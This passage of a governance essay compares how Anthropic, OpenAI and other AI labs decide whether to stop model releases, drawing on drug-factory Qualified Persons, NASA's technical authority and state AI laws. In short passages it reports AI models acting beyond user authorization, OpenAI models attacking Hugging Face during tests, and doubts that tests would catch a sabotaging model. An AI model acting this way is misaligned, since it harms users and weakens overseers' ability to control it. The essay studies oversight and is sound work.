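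An embedded assessor can get close to the models without reporting to Glaese or Chen, a combination that neither a research team nor a distant board committee can easily offer. The assessors also have reputations outside OpenAI to protect, and the prospect of publication gives them a way to be heard that employees usually lack. But the program is a pilot and OpenAI invited them in, so an assessor who hopes to return next year may hesitate to publish something embarrassing, much as an employee hesitates to oppose a launch. If an assessor finds a serious fault a week before a release, someone in OpenAI's chain of command still has to decide whether to delay the release.

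## Who can stop a release at the leading AI companies, and who has

At Anthropic, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) jointly decide whether the company's models are safe enough to release. Under version 3.4 of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, in force since July 8, 2026, in-house specialists draft a Risk Report, which assesses the dangers of Anthropic's models and whether the models' benefits justify those dangers. After colleagues look for weaknesses in the draft, Amodei and the RSO decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether the plans that depend on it can go ahead. Anthropic must then send their decision, the report and the internal criticism to its board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outside trustees who choose most of the directors.

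Anthropic publishes Risk Reports every three to six months, so it can release several models between reports. If a new model is significantly more capable than those Anthropic has publicly analyzed, the company must publish an analysis of that model, but the policy does not specify who must approve the analysis. The Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) is a firmer check on individual releases, because the officer's listed duties include approving "relevant model development or deployment decisions".

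### If Anthropic's two deciders disagree

The policy has no rule for a disagreement between the chief executive and the RSO. It may require both to approve a release, just as a launch at Larkfield needs two signatures. In that case the RSO can stop a release by refusing to sign. The RSO's duty to approve deployment decisions supports this reading, since the approval would have little purpose if a release could go ahead without it. But Anthropic may simply expect the two to agree and let the chief executive decide if they cannot, as most companies would.

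The policy also does not specify who can appoint the RSO, set their pay or dismiss them. If the chief executive can do all three, he could end a deadlock by replacing the RSO without violating the policy.

The board would not automatically learn of a deadlock either. Anthropic's duty to inform the board and the trust begins once the chief executive and the RSO have approved a Risk Report, so the two could argue for weeks before anyone had to tell the board. Anthropic could fix this with one sentence that copies the rule requiring risk staff at large American banks to report such disagreements to the board.

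At least 200 employees see the full Risk Report. Employees can report suspected breaches of the policy to the RSO or to an executive who does not answer to the RSO, and the board gets a quarterly summary of these reports. However, a chief executive who released a model over the RSO's objection might not have breached the policy, because it does not clearly forbid this.

Another part of the policy is much clearer about disagreement. An outside reviewer must examine a Risk Report if it covers a highly capable model and the public version omits important information. Any one of the RSO, the chief executive, the board and the trust can decide that the omissions are important enough. If Anthropic wrote its release rule the same way, any of the four could stop a release.

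### The RSO's other job

Jared Kaplan became RSO in 2024 and was also Anthropic's chief science officer, according to AI Productivity, a website about AI tools. He took over from Sam McCandlish, the chief technology officer and a fellow co-founder. Anthropic does not appear to have announced a new RSO since.

A chief science officer wants the company's research to succeed, while an RSO may have to keep its results from customers. Charles Cresson Wood objected to one person holding both duties, and under the three lines model, different people would hold them. As a co-founder, Kaplan presumably also owns many Anthropic shares, which could lose value if he stopped an important release.

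But Kaplan has advantages that few risk executives share. He understands how the company trains its models, and a co-founder is much harder to dismiss or ignore than someone hired to run a compliance department. According to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), the company's seven co-founders together hold 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters through a single special share. If Kaplan refused to approve a release, Amodei would be in a dispute with someone who shares control of the company with him.

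These advantages are Kaplan's own, and a successor hired from outside Anthropic would work under the same unclear rules without a founder's standing. Clarifying the rules would probably be easier now, while a founder holds the post and no dispute is under way.

### When Anthropic needs the trust's approval

Anthropic's board and trust must both approve a Risk Report if the company's case for going ahead relies heavily on "marginal risk", the danger its models add to the danger already coming from other companies' models.

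Suppose Larkfield had the same rule, and attacks succeeded in 4 of 200 attempts against its model and 3 of 200 against its rivals' existing models. If the chief executive argued that a 2% success rate is tolerable in itself, only the risk executive would have to agree. If the chief executive instead accepted that 2% is dangerous but argued that the release would change little because attackers can use a rival's model, the board and the trust would also have to approve. The model and the test results are the same in both cases, so a company that wanted to avoid the extra approval would have a reason to describe the risk as low. Anthropic's policy does not specify who judges whether marginal risk plays a large enough part in the argument to require that approval.

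In the first version of the policy, Anthropic committed to pause development and release if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Anthropic dropped this commitment in February 2026, reasoning that if careful developers paused while others went ahead, the least careful companies would set the pace. The current policy commits Anthropic to delay its most capable models in only two situations: when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model, and when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has its risks under control and Anthropic does not yet match them. A revision in April 2026 made clear that Anthropic may still choose to pause in other circumstances, according to its log of changes (Anthropic, 2026).

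### How independent the trust is

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust gained its influence over the company's board in stages. The trustees would choose one of five directors at first and eventually three, according to the original plan described in the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). They would also receive advance notice of some board actions that could materially affect the business. Kingston, a business ethics professor, says the directors they chose became a majority on April 14, 2026, when Vas Narasimhan joined the board.

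By early October the trust could fill four of the board's seven seats, a majority, but one of the four was vacant, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. The trust's three directors could therefore tie with the other three but not outvote them, and the chief executive could break ties. If the board had split evenly over a Risk Report that Amodei had approved, he could have settled the vote in his own favor, but the trust would still have had to give its separate approval.

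*Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026), a Swiss magazine's German version of a Wall Street Journal article, describes Anthropic's trust as opaque but able to stop company decisions. The trust's agreement is not public, so outsiders cannot read all the conditions under which shareholders might overrule the trust. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the documents for Anthropic's sale of shares to the public, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule it. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run the company only once enough founders have left. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic completed the sale in November. Its directors now have public shareholders to consider as well.

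Mowshowitz also thought the trust looked like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety. Its newest member, Chris Stubbs, is a Harvard astrophysicist (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). An astrophysicist may be better than most people at noticing weak statistical evidence, but the trustees will still need specialists to tell them whether a language model was tested well.

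The trust's vote on Risk Reports is also easy to remove, at least formally. The chief executive and the RSO propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the trust but does not need its consent. Directors who owe their seats to the trustees might hesitate to take away the trustees' vote, but that protection is more political than legal.

### OpenAI's advisers and its committee

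OpenAI gives its specialists less formal power than Anthropic does, but it gives its outside directors more. Under its Preparedness Framework, the company's leaders appoint a staff panel called the Safety Advisory Group, which reviews the evidence on severe risks and recommends what to do. The chief executive, or someone he designates, then decides.

The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that oversees OpenAI, can order the company to reduce a risk or halt a release. OpenAI accepted these terms in October 2025 in agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who could have opposed its plan to restructure its for-profit business. The committee can stop a release even if the model meets all of OpenAI's own risk limits. Anthropic's trustees have no comparable power over an ordinary release.

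The agreements also require OpenAI's directors to consider only its mission when they decide on safety and security, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that opposed the restructuring. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, and its *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* says Delaware law allows directors of such companies to balance shareholders' financial interests against the company's public purpose. An Anthropic director could therefore lawfully count lost sales as a reason against a six-week delay, while an OpenAI director should not.

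In practice, the difference may be smaller. A director can believe that OpenAI serves its mission best by staying ahead of less careful companies, and so reach the same decision as someone thinking about sales. The committee's chair, Carnegie Mellon computer scientist Zico Kolter, is less exposed to this pressure. He sits on the nonprofit's board but not on the company's (Lopatto and Field, 2026).

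None of this gives an AI risk executive a veto. OpenAI's 2026 Frontier Governance Framework assigns responsibility to legal entities within the group, not to a named officer. A regulator can fine those entities, but only a person can object in a meeting or refuse to sign. New York's financial regulator, by contrast, made the CISO and the highest-ranking executive at the companies it regulates sign a statement about security every year. If an OpenAI model caused a disaster, investigators would have to work out from internal records who had accepted the risk.

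### How other companies divide the decision

Most other frontier companies leave the decision entirely to management. The table compares them with Anthropic and OpenAI and gives the year of each set of rules, because companies revise them often.

| Company | Who advises | Who decides | Who can veto |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (2026) | In-house specialists | Chief executive and RSO | Board and trust, if the case relies heavily on marginal risk; perhaps the RSO |
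| OpenAI (2025) | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or a person he designates | Safety and Security Committee |
| Google DeepMind (2025) | Staff who prepare a safety case | An internal governance body | Nobody outside management |
| Meta (2025) | Internal and outside experts | Senior executives | Nobody outside management |
| Microsoft (2025) | Staff who assess the model | Executive officers responsible for AI governance, or their delegates | Nobody outside management |
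| xAI (2025) | "Risk owners" for particular dangers | Not specified | Nobody specified |

Google DeepMind's rule lets a governance body stop the wide release of a dangerous model. Once a model reaches one of the company's danger thresholds, staff have to write a safety case, a structured argument that the model is safe enough, and the company may not release the model widely until the body accepts it. But if the body's members are executives who are also responsible for the launch, the review may be only a formality.

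xAI, now part of SpaceX, has the opposite combination. Its 2025 framework set a numerical condition for release, which was that the model should answer fewer than 1 in 20 of the dangerous requests in a test. That is more precise than most companies' limits, but the framework did not clearly identify who would enforce it.

Stelling and colleagues gave Anthropic 75% for having a dedicated executive risk officer, their highest score on that measure, because it has a Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO). The score does not measure whether the RSO would prevail in a dispute with the chief executive. OpenAI's strongest check is a committee of directors, which a score for risk officers would not count.

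### Releases that someone delayed or restricted

The clearest evidence that anyone has used these powers is Kolter's May 2026 testimony in Elon Musk's lawsuit, which accused OpenAI of abandoning its nonprofit mission. Kolter said that the committee had twice "formally requested a delay of models" and had on many other occasions asked for information or more data before its final review.

This is evidence that the committee doesn't exist only for show, since it would then have no reason to delay anything. But Lopatto and Field do not name the models or say how long either delay lasted. A six-week delay while a competitor was about to launch would be much better evidence of power than two more days of testing in a quiet month, which would have barely affected OpenAI. Kolter also described requests that OpenAI apparently accepted, not orders that it resisted. Not For Private Gain, which has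 been critical of OpenAI, treats the testimony as limited evidence that the nonprofit is trying to do its job.

In September 2026 OpenAI withheld a model, GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI scraps release of new 'Astra' model over safety concerns* (Parks, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorization", meaning that it sometimes did things its users had not permitted. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026) likewise describes the decision as OpenAI's own.

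It would help to know who first proposed withholding the model. The episode is strong evidence of the safety staff's influence if they objected and the chief executive gave way, but they may have had no effect if he had already decided that the model was too unreliable to sell. Customers do not want a coding agent that deletes files without permission, so an executive might have withheld it for commercial reasons alone. Attack code that harms only strangers is a harder test of the staff's influence, because the paying customer may never notice the fault.

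Anthropic's restriction of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 comes closer to that harder test. The company judged the model so good at hacking that it gave access only to selected organizations, which were to use it to secure their own software. An open release would have hurt strangers most. The restriction also seems to have gone beyond what Anthropic's policy required. The policy's four capability thresholds cover two levels of help with chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems, and the automation of research, but not hacking.

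Anthropic presented the restriction as a company decision, and no public account seems to attribute it to Kaplan, Amodei or the board. Under the policy, Kaplan and Amodei would normally decide. If they agreed from the start, the case is evidence of how cautious they are, but not of what would have happened if they had disagreed. Anthropic also gave up less by restricting the model than it would have by abandoning it, because important customers could still use it. In June Anthropic launched a model of the same class for general use, with added safeguards.

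OpenAI slowed the training of its models in August 2026. By mid-September, both Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman were calling for AI development to slow down, and OpenAI was delaying its own sale of shares (Huo, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down*). At the end of October, twenty House Democrats asked Altman to keep the company's pause in place until independent oversight existed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*). Their request suggests that no one outside OpenAI's management could prevent it from ending the pause.

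In all these cases the company or its committee acted, and in none of them is a risk executive publicly known to have stopped a release that the chief executive wanted. Such disputes may have happened in private, since an executive who won one would have good reasons not to announce it.

### Launches that went around the reviewers

The same trial produced evidence about two launches that avoided a safety review. The first was in late 2022, months before GPT-4's public launch, when Microsoft gave users in India access to a version of the model that its joint safety board with OpenAI had not yet evaluated. Rosie Campbell, who had worked on OpenAI's team preparing for highly capable AI, described this in testimony reported in *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*. In 2024, Microsoft acknowledged that its search engine, Bing, had shown some users results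 from an early version of the model mixed in with its others, and said that the board had approved this afterward.

The joint board had the kind of power that Larkfield's risk executive would have under joint approval, but Microsoft launched without the board's approval. Approval after the launch cannot protect the first users. It also weakens the reviewers' position, because if they refused, the company would have to withdraw the product and admit that it had broken its own rule.

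In the second case, Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified that Altman had told her the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the safety board. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that she answered "no" when a lawyer asked whether she believed he had been telling the truth. Musk's lawyer identified the model as GPT-4 Turbo and argued that Altman had released it without a safety review. Piedmont Exedra reported that David Schizer, an expert on nonprofits paid by Musk's side, testified that a board should not tolerate such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe, assuming Musk's lawyers could prove their account.

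Both incidents happened before the current Safety and Security Committee existed, and Musk, who brought the lawsuit, owns a competitor. They still show that any reviewer, including a stronger committee, can stop a release only if the people running the launch wait for the review. In Murati's account, saying that the rule did not apply was enough to avoid the safety board's review without defying the board.

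Larkfield could reduce this danger with a technical lock that stops the computers serving customers from loading a new model until the risk executive enters her own digital key. The chief executive could still order someone to remove the lock, but that person would know they were bypassing a safety control, and the system would record the removal.

### The Hugging Face incident as a test of oversight

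The power to stop a release is of limited use if a model does harm before anyone proposes releasing it. OpenAI's models did so in July 2026, when they attacked Hugging Face during tests. By September the Senate was investigating, according to International Business Times' *Concerns About The Dangers Of AI Are Growing* (2026).

The public record seems to leave three questions open about OpenAI's oversight in this incident. The first is how soon someone at the company noticed what the models were doing, and how senior the first people to hear of it were. The second is how the company decided whether to continue the tests, or similar ones, before it understood what had gone wrong. The third is whether the Safety and Security Committee learned of the incident in time to affect the company's response.

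OpenAI told House Democrats that it was building an automated way to shut down its AI systems (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability*). This suggests that in July OpenAI depended at least partly on people to notice the problem and stop the models themselves. An automatic shutdown would act faster than any committee, but someone still has to decide what triggers it and who may restart the system. A research leader who wants to finish an experiment is a poor choice to make those decisions.

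The committee can require OpenAI to reduce risks as well as halt releases, so it could probably insist on safer testing if it knew about dangerous tests before they started. A committee that sees a model only at its final review will learn about them only afterward. As AI companies rely more on their own unreleased models for research, a growing share of the risk may come before the release decision, which these committees are best placed to control.

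To avoid this problem, Larkfield could require its risk executive's approval at several points. She might approve the plan for the most dangerous tests, then the model's use by the company's staff, and finally its release. Larkfield could also require her to tell the board's risk committee about any serious incident within 24 hours, so that she wouldn't be tempted to wait until the company had a reassuring explanation.

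### What the deciders know

A committee cannot use its veto well if it receives misleading or weak evidence. Natasha McCauley, an OpenAI director who voted to dismiss Altman as chief executive in 2023, testified that the board had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us". OpenAI's structure was supposed to let the nonprofit's board resist investors, but she said this depended on the company's leaders keeping the board informed. Board members had not been able to check much of what Altman told them. The board used its power to remove him, but he was back in his job within days.

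Even honest executives may not know how dangerous their models are. In October 2026 METR reviewed the conclusions about misalignment in Anthropic's latest Risk Report. Anthropic had rated the risk of catastrophic harm as of July as low. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause such harm. It gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

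METR was also not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. A board needs to know how likely the tests are to detect a problem. Suppose Larkfield's directors think there is a 10% chance that a new model would sabotage its users if it had the opportunity, and the testers find no sign of this. If the tests would catch 95% of such models and never raise a false alarm, the chance falls to about 0.6%. If they would catch only 60%, it falls to about 4%, which is seven or eight times as high. The testers could write "we found no evidence of sabotage" in either case, so directors who read only that sentence would not know which risk they were accepting.

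METR's doubts also affect who gets to decide. As long as Anthropic concludes that the risk from its models is low in itself, it does not need to rely on marginal risk, and the chief executive and the RSO can approve the report without the board or the trust. An overconfident assessment could therefore make a model look safer and keep the decision away from the people best placed to question it, even if the specialists overestimated their tests in good faith.

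After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic's directors and trustees receive the underlying report, so they may have seen the same examples. But they may not be able to interpret them as well as METR can, and METR's opinion appeared about three months after the date the assessment described. Anthropic's policy allows outside reviewers to start work after the chief executive and the RSO have decided, though the company hopes these reviews will be finished before the board and the trust consider a report.

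Since April 2026 the trust has been able to get better information by requesting an outside review of any Risk Report, and Anthropic needs the trust's approval for the choice of reviewers. Outside review is compulsory only when a report is heavily redacted and covers models that cross the policy's threshold for automating AI research. Anthropic said in November that it had met this threshold. The trustees could ask reviewers to estimate how often Anthropic's tests would miss a dangerous model, perhaps by planting faults in a test model as Anthropic did in its auditing experiment. This would give the trustees their own estimate to compare with the company's assurance that the risk is low.

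## Whether a veto needs the backing of law

Anthropic can amend most of the documents that give its trustees and its Responsible Scaling Officer their powers. OpenAI's agreements with two state attorneys general protect the powers of a committee of directors, but not those of any AI risk executive. One view is that an officer appointed by the chief executive can bind the chief executive only if the law requires the officer's signature.

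A veto that Larkfield's board gave its risk executive would last only until the board repealed it or replaced her. A statute could instead bar Larkfield from releasing a model until a qualified officer signs for it, and make signing falsely a crime. The company could still dismiss her, but that would achieve much less, because the board could not repeal the statute and her successor would face the same test results and the same penalty.

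European medicine factories have an officer with a legal veto. NASA's engineers have a strong claim to independence but no such veto, so NASA shows how much an organization can achieve without one.

### The Qualified Person in European medicine factories

Every company that makes medicines in the European Union, or imports them, must have at least one Qualified Person (QP) permanently available. The rule dates from 1975, and its current version is in Directive 2001/83/EC. Before a batch goes on sale, a QP must certify in a register that the manufacturer made and tested it as the law and the medicine's marketing authorization require. The authorization is a license that specifies the medicine's contents and the tests it must pass.

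A QP normally needs a university degree of at least four years in pharmacy, medicine, chemistry, biology or a related subject, plus two years of practical experience with a licensed manufacturer. Britain kept the system after leaving the EU, and professional bodies for pharmacists, chemists and biologists assess candidates there. Unlike Larkfield, a drug company therefore cannot give the post to a marketing executive.

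Suppose a license requires tablets to contain between 95 and 105% of the stated dose, and the laboratory measures 93%. The QP asks staff to investigate. If the laboratory made an error, a valid retest may clear the batch. If the result is correct, neither the QP nor any replacement can lawfully certify the batch. The company must destroy the tablets or, if its license allows, reprocess them. The chief executive cannot appeal to anyone inside the company. Only a regulator could make an exception, and it might do so if patients would otherwise go without the medicine.

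QPs have more discretion when something unexpected happened during manufacturing but the medicine still passed every test. EU guidance allows a QP to certify such a batch after judging that the problem did not affect quality or safety. A manager who wants the batch sold can dispute that judgment more easily than a test result of 93%.

The QP is personally answerable for the certificate. Countries can suspend a QP as soon as disciplinary proceedings begin, and some can prosecute a QP who certifies improperly. A company that sells an uncertified batch breaks the law and can lose its manufacturing license, which is worth far more than one batch.

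There is little public evidence about pressure on Qualified Persons (QPs), because companies do not publish refusals and a QP who gives in has good reason to keep quiet. The British code of practice for QPs advises those who cannot resist undue pressure to consult their professional body. Small manufacturers often hire QPs on contract, and a contractor who refuses a batch may lose a client.

Better figures come from aviation, where the US regulator lets some employees of aircraft manufacturers certify work on its behalf. Boeing surveyed its employees in this role in 2016, and a House committee later published the results. Of those who responded, 39% had perceived potential undue pressure, and 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it. When the law requires an employee's signature, managers have a reason to pressure that employee.

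The legal power to block a batch is also less useful when the required tests miss a hazard. In 2018 European regulators recalled many batches of valsartan, a blood pressure medicine, after finding that they contained NDMA, a probable human carcinogen. A Chinese supplier had changed its manufacturing process in 2012, and the new process could produce NDMA. QPs had the power to stop those batches, but they certified the medicine for years because the required tests did not look for NDMA.

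### NASA's technical authority

The space shuttle Columbia broke apart on February 1, 2003, killing its crew of seven. A piece of foam had struck its left wing during launch. Engineers had asked for images of the wing while the shuttle was in orbit, but managers did not obtain them. The accident board found that concern about the schedule had affected such decisions, and that the shuttle program had granted itself more than 3,000 waivers for parts whose failure could be catastrophic. More than a third of these waivers had not been reviewed in ten years.

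The board recommended an independent technical authority that would control the shuttle's technical requirements and have the sole power to waive them. The authority would also decide what counted as an anomaly and verify for itself that a shuttle was ready to launch. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for the program's costs or schedule.

NASA first gave this authority to its chief engineer, who delegated it to subject specialists. Under Michael Griffin, who became administrator in 2005, it moved to a system that works mainly through the engineering and safety organizations at its field centers, whose budgets do not come from the projects they oversee. When these organizations disagree with a project manager, the dispute can go up both chains of command to the administrator. In the meantime, the manager may proceed at risk but has to tell the next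 level of management. The people who would bear a risk to human safety, usually the astronauts or someone who speaks for them, must also consent to it. An AI company would find that hard to copy because it doesn't know most of the people its models might hurt.

The new system's first major test came in June 2006, at the review before the second shuttle flight after the accident. The chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and the head of safety, Bryan O'Connor, both recommended against launching until NASA had redesigned some of the foam on the fuel tank. Griffin overruled them. He reasoned that NASA might lose a shuttle to foam but not its crew, who could shelter in the International Space Station until a rescue. Scolese and O'Connor accepted this argument about the crew and did not take their objection further. The shuttle launched on July 4 and returned safely, but that does not show that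 Griffin was right, since even a flight with a 1% chance of disaster would very probably end well.

The engineers had more success in February 2009, after a valve broke on the previous shuttle flight. At a review that lasted about 13 hours, the shuttle program favored launching, but the engineering and safety organizations said they were not ready to approve it. NASA postponed the flight, did more tests and launched in March.

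All 22 shuttle missions after Columbia returned safely. The technical authority may have helped, but NASA had also changed the fuel tank and begun inspecting each shuttle in orbit. The engineers won a delay of several weeks from managers who wanted to fly, which suggests that officers can influence decisions without a legal veto. But they could not overrule the administrator, which supports the narrower view that officers need a legal veto to bind the head of an organization. The technical authority also rests largely on NASA's own policies, which a later administrator can weaken. In July 2025 several hundred current and former employees signed a public letter objecting to any changes to the technical authority made for reasons other than safety.

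### What AI releases lack

A QP can compare a batch with a license that a regulator has already approved, but Larkfield's risk executive has no such document. Larkfield's testers succeeded in 4 of 200 attacks, and no regulator has decided what rate is acceptable. A rule requiring her signature would force her to decide without helping her do so. Her position is closer to that of Scolese and O'Connor, who read the same evidence as Griffin and judged it differently.

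Medicines and shuttles have a clear moment of release. A batch of tablets does not change after it leaves the factory, and a shuttle either launches or stays on the ground. AI companies also release models, but they use them internally for months before release, and afterward they adjust the safeguards and connect the models to new tools. A signature at release on March 1, for example, would not cover an attack during a test in January or a safeguard that engineers loosened in April. The law could require a new signature for each important change, but someone would have to define which changes were important.

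Liability for signing wrongly is useful only if someone can later show that the signature was wrong. An inspector can find the 93% result in the QP's file. If someone used Larkfield's model to help attack a hospital, the company's risk executive could say that she had considered a 2% success rate acceptable, and a court would have no agreed limit to contradict her with. Severe penalties might then make her refuse nearly everything, because only signing could ruin her. A specification reduces that danger for QPs, who have little reason to refuse a batch that meets every requirement.

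A refusal also holds back a larger share of output at an AI company than at a drug factory, so the AI company's risk executive can't make refusals routine the way a QP can. If a drug factory makes 200 similar batches a year, a QP who rejects one holds back 0.5% of its output. If Larkfield releases three major models a year, its risk executive holds back a third of them by refusing one.

### What AI law requires inside companies

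California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. Under the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, the framework must describe how the company reviews its risk assessments when it decides whether to deploy a model or use it extensively internally. It must also describe the internal governance that ensures the company follows these processes. The law does not require a named safety officer or give anyone a veto.

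State law does require the company to comply with its own framework. If Larkfield's framework promised that no model would be released without the risk executive's approval, releasing one over her objection would break the law. A company can therefore give its officer a veto with some legal force. Modest fines limit that force, as does the rule on amendments, which gives the company 30 days to publish a changed framework and its reasons for the change. Larkfield could apparently delete the veto, release the model the next day and publish its explanation a few weeks later.

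A company can also choose what to put in the document that the law enforces. In May 2026, OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework to show how it meets Californian and European requirements (OpenAI, 2026). The company said that its separate Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach and included practices that go beyond what the law requires. It is unclear whether a court would treat those extra practices as binding.

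New York came closer to creating a responsible officer. The RAISE Act, as introduced in March 2025, required developers to name senior staff responsible for compliance, according to the New York State Senate's text. An outside auditor would have checked each year whether the company had given those people enough power. The bill also banned deploying any model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. The Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025) shows that the version the legislature passed in June 2025 kept that ban.

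Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to change it. She objected that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Her complaint has some merit, since "unreasonable risk" gives an officer much less guidance than a drug license does. But the amendments mostly removed the obligations instead of making them more specific. Hochul signed the amendments on March 27, 2026, and the law takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

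The final text, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), closely follows California's. It includes neither the ban nor the provision for responsible senior staff. Developers must name three contacts, the first of whom answers inquiries from officials rather than deciding on releases. They also need a current disclosure statement to operate in the state, but it covers matters such as ownership and addresses, not whether a model is safe.

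The penalties shrank as well. The original bill allowed a fine of up to 5% of the computing cost of training a company's frontier models for a first violation and 15% for later ones. If Larkfield had spent $400 million on computing for training, those limits would have been $20 million and $60 million. Under the final law, they are $1 million and $3 million. Only the original limits are large enough to affect a dispute over a launch worth $40 million.

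A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services will administer the act. The department already requires security officers at financial companies to report to their boards, so it has experience regulating internal roles. The act allows the office to consider further reporting requirements but does not clearly allow it to create a veto. A May 2026 bill, assigned to the Senate's internet and technology committee, would have the office set minimum standards for the frameworks (New York State Senate, 2026).

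The EU Code of Practice has the most detailed rules on who does what. Under its safety and security chapter, companies are to assign four kinds of responsibility for systemic risk. A committee of the board or another independent body oversees the company's risk processes. Executives who run activities such as research are responsible for the risks those activities create. At least one other executive, such as a chief risk officer, supports and monitors this work, and someone such as the head of internal audit gives the board assurance about it. This is essentially the three lines model with the board added.

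Under the code, the executive who monitors the risks must not also be responsible for the business activities that create them, such as research and product development. This would make it hard for OpenAI to assign the role to Mark Chen or Mia Glaese, who are both responsible for research, or for Anthropic to assign it to Jared Kaplan if he is still chief science officer. Either company may have given the role to someone else. Everyone with responsibility for the risks should also have adequate staff, information and computing power. But the code is voluntary, and it does not make any executive's signature a condition of release.

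### Who may grant waivers in US agencies

The Office of Management and Budget's *Memo 25-21* (2025) requires every US government agency to appoint a chief AI officer. It also sets minimum safeguards for "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a main basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Agencies must test such a system before using it, assess its effects and have someone who did not help develop the system review the assessment. They must stop using any system that does not meet the requirements.

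Only the chief AI officer may waive a requirement, and the officer cannot delegate this power. The officer must explain in writing why following the requirement would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would unacceptably impede critical operations. The agency reports each waiver to the Office of Management and Budget within 30 days and publishes a summary. The officer reviews each waiver every year. The National Archives allows waivers only in "exceptional circumstances", according to the National Law Review. The chief AI officer must also certify any pilot project that is exempt from the safeguards.

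This resembles the sole waiver power that the Columbia board wanted for NASA's engineers. But the board wanted those engineers to have no responsibility for schedules, whereas a chief AI officer must promote the use of AI. The White House's *AI Memo Fact Sheet* (2025) describes the officers as "change agents and AI advocates". Charles Cresson Wood criticized this conflict of duties in companies.

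An agency can also avoid needing a waiver by deciding that a system is not high-impact. FedScoop reported that the Department of Energy exempted two systems at Oak Ridge National Laboratory from the safeguards this way, including Microsoft's Copilot assistant. That classification may have been correct for an office assistant. Some agencies reclassified systems around the April 3, 2026 deadline, and a few seem to have missed it, according to FedScoop's *OMB’s AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies*.

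The chief AI officer can reverse such a decision at any time and declare a system high-impact. If the system lacks the required safeguards, the agency must then stop using it unless the officer grants a waiver. The officer therefore has an indirect veto over systems that break the rules, but agencies do not generally need the officer's approval to deploy a system that follows them. Another official can sign to accept the remaining risk, and the memo tells agencies to place that responsibility at the lowest appropriate level.

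| Rules | Named officer | Veto | Duty to describe governance |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | No | Only if a company's own framework creates one | Yes |
| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Contacts for inquiries only | Only if a company's own framework creates one | Yes |
| EU Code of Practice (voluntary) | An executive to monitor risk, separate from research and product work | No | Yes |
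| US agency rules | Chief AI officer | Over waivers and exempt pilots, and indirectly over systems that break the rules | Yes, in public compliance plans |

### Giving the power to block to someone outside

Governments could instead hold the power to block a release, as they partly do in Europe. The AI Act allows the European Commission to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and to fine its provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the Commission does not approve each model before its release.

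In June 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each published a proposal for the United States. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) would require the most capable models to be evaluated before release by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. CAISI would recommend changes, and the company would have to publish the findings and its response. CAISI's job, though, would be "not to approve or block deployments". If CAISI missed its deadline, the company could release the model without penalty.

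*Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), a critique for the Institute for Security and Technology with the same title as OpenAI's proposal, pointed out that this requirement would bind companies only as far as CAISI had the staff to keep up. If five companies each submitted three models a year and every evaluation took two months, two CAISI teams could evaluate only 12 of the 15 models, and the other three would reach the public without an evaluation. Khan also noted that there are no agreed methods for measuring some of the dangers CAISI would assess, such as loss of control over an AI system.

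Anthropic (2026) proposed that government should eventually be able to block or deter dangerous releases, and offered several ways to design this power. In its *Advanced AI Framework*, companies would test for four kinds of catastrophic risk and hire an independent evaluator, who would publish a review. An agency could act if a company skipped these steps, used an unqualified evaluator or gave the evaluator too little time or access. It could also act if the company's assessment or the evaluator's found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards. The agency could fine the company, forbid it to deploy further models until it fixed the problem or, in extreme cases, restrict a model already in use.

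Several of Anthropic's options would limit the agency, such as by requiring it to go to court before imposing a penalty or by barring it from acting on its own opinion of a model's danger. These limits address a reasonable fear that officials would use the power to punish companies they disliked. The limits would also make the proposal weaker than an approval system, because a company might release a model first and face the agency afterward.

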